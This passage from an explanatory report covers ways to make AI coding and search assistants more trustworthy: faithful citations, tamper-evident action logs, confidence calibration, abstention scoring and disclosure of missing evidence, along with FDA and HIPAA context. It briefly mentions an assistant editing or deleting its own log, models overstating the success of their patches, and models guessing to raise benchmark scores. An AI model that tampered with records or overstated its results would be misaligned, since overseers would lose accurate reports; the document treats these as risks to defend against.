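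Van Dort and Heuss found that the activations at the answer itself were not among the most important. They had expected otherwise, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at the answer. They conclude that citation relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

This doesn't show that the model's citations were unfaithful, because the study didn't trace how the model produced its answers. The processes behind its answers and citations might share important parts. The study covers one model with eight billion parameters, released in 2024, mostly answering one-fact questions from a single short document. On a harder test with several documents, strengthening the parts the researchers had identified raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Larger models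 may cite differently. The study is a good reason not to assume that citations are faithful, but it doesn't show how often today's assistants give unfaithful ones.

Anyone who controls the harness can do a rougher check by reading the log. If the assistant cites the returns policy but never opened the file or received any of its text, the citation is almost certainly unfaithful. If the file was in the context, the model could have used it. Running the task again without the file gives a further clue, but the model might reach the same answer from another source.

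### Outdated and unreliable sources

Even if a source supports a claim and the model used it, the source may be out of date and therefore a bad basis for the claim. In the EBU's study, assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, where a page could become outdated within a day. Companies have the same problem with old versions of their own policies. Citing a source's title, version and date helps readers notice when it is outdated.

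In one of the EBU's examples, a Radio France evaluator asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a factual source, misquoted it, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Checking only that the link worked would have missed these errors, because the link led to a real page from a well-known newspaper. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) described another case of poor sourcing, in which chatbots used material from an outlet under EU sanctions.

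The evidence on the quality of Google's sources is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible websites, on average, than the first page of ordinary results. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found the reverse on four of six credibility criteria, with more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites. The two studies used different questions and measures of quality, so both could be right. Better sources would not solve the other citation problems, though, because Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

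### Whether people check

All of this matters more because readers seem to rarely open the sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Low click rates don't always mean carelessness, since people may skip a link because the answer doesn't matter much to them.

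Citations can affect trust even when readers don't open them. Silvello cites a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which people placed too much trust in answers with citations, even random ones. But sources can help people who use them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which verifiable sources made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to rely on its answers, right or wrong.

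PaperTrail tries to make answers easier to check by splitting both the answer and the source papers into individual claims and matching them. When a user selects a claim in the answer, the interface highlights the matching claim in a paper along with its evidence. Unlike an ordinary list of citations, it also shows what the answer omits. It lists the missing relevant claims in red and shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

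Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a standard interface that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence. One task was to compare four papers, and the other was to defend one of them against criticism.

| Average | Standard interface | PaperTrail |
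|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model and was harder to use. The differences in confidence and in how much of the draft participants kept could easily be due to chance.

The result is discouraging, but the measure of editing is crude. It counts correcting a serious error the same as changing the style, and someone who carefully checked a sound draft would have little reason to edit it. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took around 90 seconds to process. The study excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished it, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly. A faster tool might do better, but the study suggests that more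 detail about sources won't change what people do if they lack the time to act on it.

For the refund answer, one prominent warning that the voucher rule has no source would probably help the developer more than a panel that matches every statement with its evidence.

### Recording what an assistant did

The harness should record the assistant's actions as they happen. An explanation with good citations doesn't establish what the assistant did to the code, and the model's own account may omit a failed step.

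Papantoniou and Hilton (2026), in *ANASSA*, propose such a record for assistants that analyse maps and other location data. Their design requires that someone can reconstruct every released decision without access to the model's hidden reasoning, so it keeps the data, plans, model and tool versions, settings, policy decisions, checks, human decisions and failures. In their worked example, two coordinate systems don't match and the system revises its plan, so the record includes the mismatch and both versions of the plan. They assessed the design by analysis and with an invented example. Nobody has yet measured whether an investigator could work out what happened from its records, or how long that would take.

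For the refund patch, a record might contain:

```
Request:    ticket 4127 and the developer's instruction
Limits:     refund rule, version 3
Software:   exact versions of the model, harness and tools
Inputs:     refund code, version 81f2
            prices, voucher and refund from the ticket
Calls:      run_tests "refunds"             reproduced the fault
            edit_file giftcards/balance     refused: outside the task
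            send_message refunds manager    asked for the voucher rule
            edit_file refunds/voucher_split changed 14 lines
            run_tests "refunds"             all passed
Decision:   refunds manager: split vouchers by price
Approval:   refunds manager, for this exact edit
Result:     patch c90a; payment logs not checked
```

The record should include the refused edit, even though it changed nothing, so the developer can see that the limit worked and that the gift card code may have the same fault. The decision and the approval should have separate entries because the manager could have chosen the right rule and then approved code that didn't follow it.

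A record like this lets someone reconstruct what happened, but not necessarily repeat it, because the same model can answer the same input differently and its provider may later withdraw it. The record should therefore include the model's outputs and the tools' results, not just the inputs and settings needed to run the job again. Data can also change. Silvello points out that a model using a database should often cite a query and its result at a particular time. If the refund assistant had looked up last month's refunds, a link to the refund database would not show which figures it received. The harness should mask sensitive fields in the record where possible.

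### The W3C PROV model

A flat list shows the order of events but not how they depend on one another. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes those connections in a form that different programs can read. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a rule. An activity is something that happens over time, such as an edit. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Part of the refund record would look roughly like this:

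```
patch              wasGeneratedBy      the edit
the edit           used                refund code, version 81f2
the edit           used                voucher rule
voucher rule       wasAttributedTo     refunds manager
the edit           wasAssociatedWith   coding assistant
coding assistant   actedOnBehalfOf     developer
```

A program can follow these links from the patch to the voucher rule, and from the rule to the manager. It can also follow them in reverse, so if the manager later changes the rule, the program can find every edit that used the old version.

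PROV provides the structure, but it has no standard terms for a tool call that the harness refused or an approval that covers a single edit, so a company has to define its own. Silvello notes that PROV-based formats exist for collections of facts, but that developers haven't built them into systems that use language models.

### Marking code that AI wrote

The record is useful only if people can find it from the code. Git, the software that most developers use to track changes, groups changes into commits and can show which commit last altered each line. A commit message can end with labelled lines called trailers, and some coding assistants add one that lists them as co-authors.

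The Linux kernel project has a stricter convention. Under its guidelines, contributors should name the assistant and model version in an "Assisted-by" trailer. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, which certifies the right to contribute the code. This separates how the code was produced from who is responsible for it, a distinction that most developers in the surveys also wanted to keep.

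Trailers describe a whole commit, so they can't distinguish the assistant's lines from the developer's if both are in it. Committing the assistant's changes separately preserves the distinction, at least until somebody combines the commits or reformats the file. The tool or the developer also has to add the trailer, and code pasted from a chat window usually arrives unmarked.

Knowing that AI wrote a line of code barely helps a reader judge whether it is correct. More useful commit trailers for the refund patch would give the ticket number and the address of the full record. A developer who wonders in two years why the shop splits vouchers by price could then trace the line through its commit to the manager's decision.

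### Protecting the record from changes

If the log is an ordinary file in the project folder, the assistant may be able to edit or delete it while doing other work. The harness should send each entry to a separate service where neither the assistant nor the developer can change it.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. The log stores a code hᵢ with each entry eᵢ, calculated from that entry and the previous code:

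hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone alters the fourth of ten entries to hide a failed test, the fourth code no longer matches. Correcting that code makes the fifth wrong, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code from the fourth onwards. To make this detectable, the service can regularly send the latest code to another organisation or store it on a system that the same people can't change. An altered log would then end in a different code from the saved copy.

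The chain can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded, such as a command that the developer ran in another window. It also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. If the assistant misread the manager's reply and the log contains only the assistant's summary, the chain will preserve the mistake. The harness should store the original reply from the messaging service, with the sender's identity and the time.

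## Signalling low confidence and missing evidence

A complete record of the refund job shows what the assistant did, but not how likely its diagnosis is to be right. The refund code takes the whole $20 voucher off the returned $30 item, and the assistant has reproduced the $10 refund with test data. But if support staff can also enter refunds by hand, someone may have typed the wrong amount, in which case fixing the code would not have prevented this complaint. The payment log would show which explanation is right, but the assistant can't open it.

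The assistant might reasonably conclude that the code is 80% likely to be the cause, because the available evidence favours that explanation without ruling out the other. More reasoning can't make up for the evidence missing from the unopened log, but someone with access could settle the question in a minute. The assistant needs to report both its estimate and the fact that it couldn't open the log, so that the developer knows which explanation is more likely and that there is an easy way to check.

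Low confidence and missing evidence don't always occur together. If staff almost never enter refunds by hand, the assistant can be 98% sure that a refund wasn't entered by hand without seeing the log. If a fault appears at random, the assistant may have every relevant log and still be unsure of the cause.

### Estimating confidence

The confidence estimates that take the least computation come from **token probabilities**. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. However, that probability depends on the wording as well as the content. "The refund code" and "the voucher calculation" may refer to the same cause, but the probability of that cause is split between the two phrases.

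A measure called P(True) reduces this problem. The software shows the model its own answer, offers "correct" and "incorrect" as lettered options, and reads the probability the model assigns to the letter for "correct". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured P(True) in a fresh chat and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

**Stated confidence** requires only a question, such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" It works with any model, but the reply is generated text like any other. A review, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reports that models rarely hedge unprompted and tend to be strongly overconfident when asked. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with instructions that could refer to more than one thing, and found that the models' stated beliefs about the possible meanings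 were better calibrated than their raw probabilities, particularly when the instructions were vague.

**Agreement among repeated answers** is another signal. The software puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure of how spread out the groups are, called semantic entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

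semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all ten answers give the refund code as the cause, the entropy is 0. If eight give the code and two give a typing error, it is 0.72, and an even split gives 1. The method ignores differences in wording, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, and if all ten answers repeat the same misconception, the entropy is still 0.

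**Probes** are small separate programs that learn, from past tasks with known outcomes, which patterns in a model's internal activity tend to accompany success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) applies probes to coding agents and estimates the chance of success from all the steps of a task. In live use, the model already computes the values a probe needs, so the probe doesn't require a second run. But a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity. It may not get token probabilities either, in which case it has to rely on repeated answers and stated confidence.

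### Calibration and coverage

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose an assistant has diagnosed 100 faults:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Coverage if it answers only at this level or above | Share of those answers that are wrong |
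|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 70% | 19% |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 100% | 31% |

The gaps are 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is:

0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 percentage points

The last two columns show the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers. If this assistant gives a diagnosis only when it is 95% confident, it makes 4 mistakes but withholds 33 correct diagnoses. If it always gives one, 69 are correct and 31 are wrong. Better calibration alone doesn't remove this trade-off, but a signal that separated right diagnoses from wrong ones more cleanly would.

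*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, checked whether its two answers to each question were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most people who rely on the answers at work would accept losing that many correct answers to avoid so many wrong ones.

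The assistant in the table overstates its confidence at every level, but a higher figure still means a better chance of being right. Many real signals behave the same way. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested models that look for security holes and other defects in code, and concluded that a signal can be useful for ranking but unsafe as a probability. Calibration errors reached 48.65% for security holes and 72.13% for defects, yet many of the same signals ranked predictions fairly well by reliability. No single measure worked well for both tasks and all models. A developer could therefore use such a signal to decide which patches to review first, but should not take "90%" to mean a 90% chance of being right.

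If past results are available, software can use them to correct this assistant's confidence figures, for example by learning that "80%" means 70%. According to *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), earlier research found that a simple correction of this kind is enough for most code-generation tasks but not for program repair, which includes the refund job.

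### Why models guess

Some guessing begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a similar limit for pretrained models.

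These results don't make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains. However, most tests don't reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a coding assistant's patch passes a project's tests. An assistant that correctly reports that it can't fix a fault gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch.

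Developers choose models, training data and methods partly by such scores, so the incentive affects the models themselves. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. With a chosen threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If c is the chance that the answer is correct, then:

expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

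This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better than abstaining. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. The ask-or-act rule has the same structure, except that the assistant asks a person instead of abstaining.

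The scoring rule also reverses the ranking of the three policies in the table. With no penalty, diagnosing only at 95% confidence scores 36, diagnosing at 80% or above scores 57, and always diagnosing scores 69. With a penalty of 3, the scores are 24, 18 and −24. The middle policy then scores lower than the first because the diagnoses it adds are right only 70% of the time. That is below the 75% threshold, even though the assistant's confidence in them is at least 80%.

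### Results for 2026 models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in business, health, law, software engineering and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In April 2026, the best score was 33, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

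The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, which is most of the 32% it did not get right.

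The 8-point difference in net score therefore hides a much larger difference in how often the models answer incorrectly. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly zero. This comparison is a little unfair, since the benchmark doesn't use that penalty and Claude might abstain more if told about it. But it shows why a company should choose a model according to how serious errors would be in its own work.

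It is unclear how well models adjust to a stated penalty. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon's November 2026 study suggests that models can abstain more for reasons that have little to do with the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

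The models' uncertainty about their answers doesn't fully explain this result. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Most of them had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to today's best assistants.

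Moon also moved the threshold out of the model. Ordinary software corrected the P(True) figures using questions with known answers, then allowed an answer only if its corrected figure was above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never produces more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method worked clearly better than the "I abstain" instruction. However, when Moon based the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%. A company that puts such a threshold in its harness should calibrate it on tasks like its own.

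### Checking for missing evidence

A confidence figure may not show that an assistant lacks the evidence for an answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed either the correct option or necessary clinical information from medical questions, so the right response was to abstain. With the correct option removed, GPT-4o abstained most often, at 38.2%, while GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 80.8% of cases. These are older models, and the multiple-choice format probably encouraged them to choose something. Still, a coding assistant is in a similar position when a ticket wrongly assumes that the fault is in the code.

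A sufficiency check assesses whether the evidence is adequate as a separate step from answering the question. After a search, the harness prompts the model with "Do these passages contain everything needed to answer?" If they don't, the assistant can search again, answer from general knowledge and label the answer as such, or abstain. The separate step matters because a model may generate a plausible answer from its training with high confidence, even though the passages don't support it.

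The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could tell when search results were useless, even though most kept searching. The researchers asked for a one-word judgement, "useful" or "useless", in a copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect the task. All but one of the models also recognised 77–98% of the useful passages. When the harness enforced the limit of five useless results, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

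However, most of the useless results came from unrelated questions, which made them easy to spot. In ordinary work, a passage can be relevant but insufficient. The refund code is highly relevant to the complaint, but the assistant can't tell from it whether a person typed the amount. To catch this, the check has to begin with a list of what would establish the answer. Here, the assistant needs evidence that the code can produce a $10 refund and that this customer's refund came from the code, but it has evidence only for the first.

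The answer should also report **which sources the assistant searched**. The harness can build this list from its log:

```
refund code         read
returns policy      read; does not mention vouchers
earlier tickets     searched for "voucher refund"; no matches
payment log         refused: outside the task
```

The entries "no matches" and "refused" need different responses. A search with no matches is weak evidence that no similar complaint exists, since a second search with other words might find one, but a refusal is no evidence about what the log contains. An ordinary connection error should have its own label because trying again may fix it. If the search filter hides documents that the assistant isn't permitted to read for the task, the assistant should write "I found no voucher rule in the documents available for this task", not "There is no voucher rule".

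**Unchecked parts of a task** are harder to identify. For code, the harness can record which changed lines ran during the tests and list the rest. But a line can run without any test checking its result. For example, the refund tests might run the new voucher calculation for an order in euros but never compare the refund with the correct amount. The assistant can list the cases that matter, such as foreign currencies, several vouchers on one order and a second return, and match each with a test. It may leave out cases if its understanding of refunds is incomplete, so the developer should be able to add to the list.

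### Long tasks and code

As in the calculation for scheduled stops, small chances of error add up over a long job. At 99% per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even easy steps aren't perfectly reliable. The best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

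The multiplication can be too pessimistic, because a coding assistant often notices a mistake when a test fails and then corrects it. A wrong assumption is more dangerous because the later work may be consistent with it. If the assistant assumes that the refund code caused the complaint, it will write test data, a patch and new tests that fit together, but none of them shows whether somebody typed the amount by hand. The assistant can therefore become more confident as it works, without any new evidence for the assumption.

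In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each model to estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model had succeeded. They used 100 difficult repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to about four files on average. The models reviewed the finished patches and could explore the code, but they couldn't run the tests.

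| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. Given one successful patch and one failed patch, GPT's estimates favoured the successful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Estimates made before any code existed were slightly better, at 62%. All three models showed the same pattern, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

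Kaddour and colleagues suspect that merely seeing a plausible patch raises a model's confidence. In one task, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A harness that stopped a job whenever confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

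Asking the reviewing model to find bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success improved its calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the average price of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the model gave a small patch that failed an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but only 25% in a bug-finding review, where it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

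For GPT, though, the bug-finding instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches almost equally. A simple statistical correction did much better, reducing its calibration error to 0.01. But low calibration error doesn't make the estimates very informative. A model that succeeds on 35% of tasks and always reports "35%" is perfectly calibrated, yet the developer learns nothing about which patches to review. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failed patches, so their bug-finding reviews may have added some information.

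A second opinion from another model was not much of a safeguard either. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones complete many more tasks, which by itself would shrink the gap between confidence and success. The results are still a reason for developers to give more weight to a test that the assistant ran than to its estimate that the patch works. Tests also have limits, particularly for security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most research on confidence in generated code concerns whether the code works, not whether it is secure.

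### What readers do with uncertainty

Even a good estimate is useful only if it helps the reader make a better decision. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, some also saw how uncertain it was, and some saw both, along with guidance on what people and the AI could each do.

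Showing uncertainty alone improved neither the joint performance of the person and the AI nor people's understanding of the system. With guidance added, people were significantly better at relying on themselves when that was the right choice, and overall performance improved somewhat. The difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more than participants' skill with numbers.

A likely explanation is that an uncertainty display gives people a reason to doubt the AI but no reason to trust their own judgment instead. The refund assistant could give the developer a reason to use their own knowledge by stating what it doesn't know: "I have read all the refund code, but I can't see how support staff enter refunds. You may know whether they do it by hand."

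**Numbers** are compact and easy for software to use, but a single number for a whole answer can hide differences in confidence between its parts. The refund assistant may be almost certain about what the code does and much less certain that the code caused this complaint. Pattern Playground's *Expressed uncertainty*, a guide for designers, describes an experiment with 5,151 participants in which a single label or percentage for an answer changed their initial trust only slightly. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. After an error, trust fell further if the answer had been marked high-confidence, which is a good reason not to display inflated figures.

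In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) worked through complex cases with 12 clinicians and found that the clinicians disliked probabilistic language. They also disliked interfaces with several layers, so hiding the details behind a click may not be a good compromise. The clinicians often scanned the output for one confirming fact and moved on, which suggests putting the main doubt next to the conclusion.

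Numbers are also a poor way to express some kinds of uncertainty. In *Beyond Quantification*, Flynn (2025) summarises an argument by Delacroix and colleagues that professionals face questions with several legitimate interpretations, as well as questions for which they lack facts. Whether it is fair to take the whole voucher off one item is a question of the first kind. An answer of "70% fair" would give the refunds manager false precision, while a short account of what each rule means for customers would help.

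Words such as "probably" fit naturally into an answer and can apply to a single claim, but people may interpret them differently. In a puzzle experiment with 210 participants, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that hedging changed how confident the AI seemed and what people decided. But when the model's own estimates determined where to signal uncertainty, the signal could do more harm than good. A misplaced hedge can make people reject a correct choice and feel confident in a wrong one.

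**Highlighted passages** show readers what to check. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* gives the example of colouring tokens that the model assigned a low probability. Microsoft warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users. A token can have a low probability because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Highlighting also can't reveal missing evidence. Every word of the refund diagnosis could have a high probability, so nothing would be highlighted even though the payment log was missing.

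**Lists of unchecked items** can show the reader what is missing and what to do about it. *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, contrasts "I'm reasonably sure" with "I'm reasonably sure, but I haven't checked whether this address has a unit number". A reader can act on the second by checking the address. The argument is convincing, but none of these experiments compared such lists directly with numbers or highlights. The NASA test of PaperTrail is a warning against long lists, because participants who saw its list of missing claims did not edit the draft more.

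### The objection that people ignore constant hedging

If every answer contains a warning, people will probably stop reading the warnings. Of the 100 diagnoses in the table, 31 are wrong, and a warning on all of them would not help readers see which are more likely to be wrong. If the assistant warns only when its confidence is 60%, 18 of the 30 diagnoses with a warning are wrong (60%), compared with 13 of the other 70 (19%), so the warnings are worth reading.

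There is little direct evidence on the effects of too much hedging. tianpan.co describes a 2025 study in which people preferred a medium amount of expressed uncertainty to confident assertion or constant hedging. Trust and task performance were both highest at the medium level, regardless of how accurate the model was. This supports the objection to constant hedging, but it also means that moderate hedging can make an inaccurate model seem trustworthy. Anthropic's test of approval prompts also supports the objection, since people refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. However, a prompt interrupts work in a way that a hedge doesn't, so the comparison is imperfect.

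AI assistants currently seem to hedge too little more often than too much. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* links the overconfident language of current models to experiments in which people relied too much on the models and made more errors. The objection to hedging is a good argument against putting a standard disclaimer under every answer, but not against giving a specific warning when the assistant has a specific reason for doubt.

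For the refund job, the assistant could put this at the top of its report:

```
Likely cause:      the refund code takes the whole voucher off the
                   returned item. Reproduced with test data.
Also possible:     someone entered this refund by hand.
Would settle it:   the payment log for this order, which this task
                   cannot open.
Not checked:       orders with more than one voucher.
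```

The report gives no percentage because the assistant has no record of past diagnoses to calibrate one against. The developer can ask whoever is responsible for the payment log to look up one order, and add a test for multiple vouchers before accepting the patch.

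## What medicine, law and regulators already require

No law specifically requires the refund assistant to report that it couldn't open the payment log. But when software recommends a treatment to an American doctor, how it reports a missing test result can help determine whether it legally counts as a medical device.

### A doctor's chance to check the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts certain software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of that exemption.

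To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as continuous glucose readings. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

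For the last criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, what information it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The user should be able to identify the sources, for example by the date or version of a guideline. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing or corrupted data. In one example, software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease shows how the patient's details match the guideline criteria and reports any expected information missing from the record.

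That covers much of source tracing and part of uncertainty signalling, but it doesn't include a confidence percentage. FDA also advises developers to put the information most important to the decision first and make further detail available, to avoid overload.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees a similar tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

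These criteria are conditions for an exemption. A tool that fails them isn't banned, but its developer has to deal with the device rules. The exemption depends on whether the software makes review possible, and a doctor may still not do the review. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians tended to skim, but engaged more deeply when they wrote a note to a specialist and used it as the prompt. Only five clinicians took part in that phase.

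The rules for generative AI in medical devices are less settled. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, which was open for comment until 19 October. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

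The FDA's discussion paper rates risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the paper, the FDA asks whether agents need additional oversight but proposes no separate rules for them. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

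### The minimum necessary patient data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health records. Its Privacy Rule generally requires healthcare organisations to take reasonable steps to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that an organisation must identify which people or groups need access to patient information, what kinds they need, and under what conditions. If they need entire medical records, the organisation's policy must say so and justify it. Routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol, but unusual ones need individual review. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also binds business associates, which are outside companies that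 handle patient information for a healthcare organisation. These can include the supplier of an AI assistant.

This resembles least privilege but is looser, because organisations can set access by role without reviewing each use. A doctor's role may justify access to entire records, and an assistant that uses the doctor's login would inherit that access even for drafting a billing letter. The letter needs only a few fields, so the doctor's role is a poor reason to give the assistant entire records.

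The rule also exempts disclosures to healthcare providers, and requests by them, for treatment. This makes sense because a missing detail could harm a patient, but it means an assistant helping with treatment may lawfully receive much more than a strict task-by-task limit would allow. HHS last revised its explanation of the rule in 2003, so the explanation doesn't cover how much information an assistant should receive.

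A revised HIPAA Privacy Rule will take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*. The final rule came almost six years after the proposal (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). HHS says the changes promote information sharing for care coordination while protecting privacy. The existing rule applies until then, but a hospital setting up an assistant's access now should check its policy against the new text.

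### What physicians want from a tool

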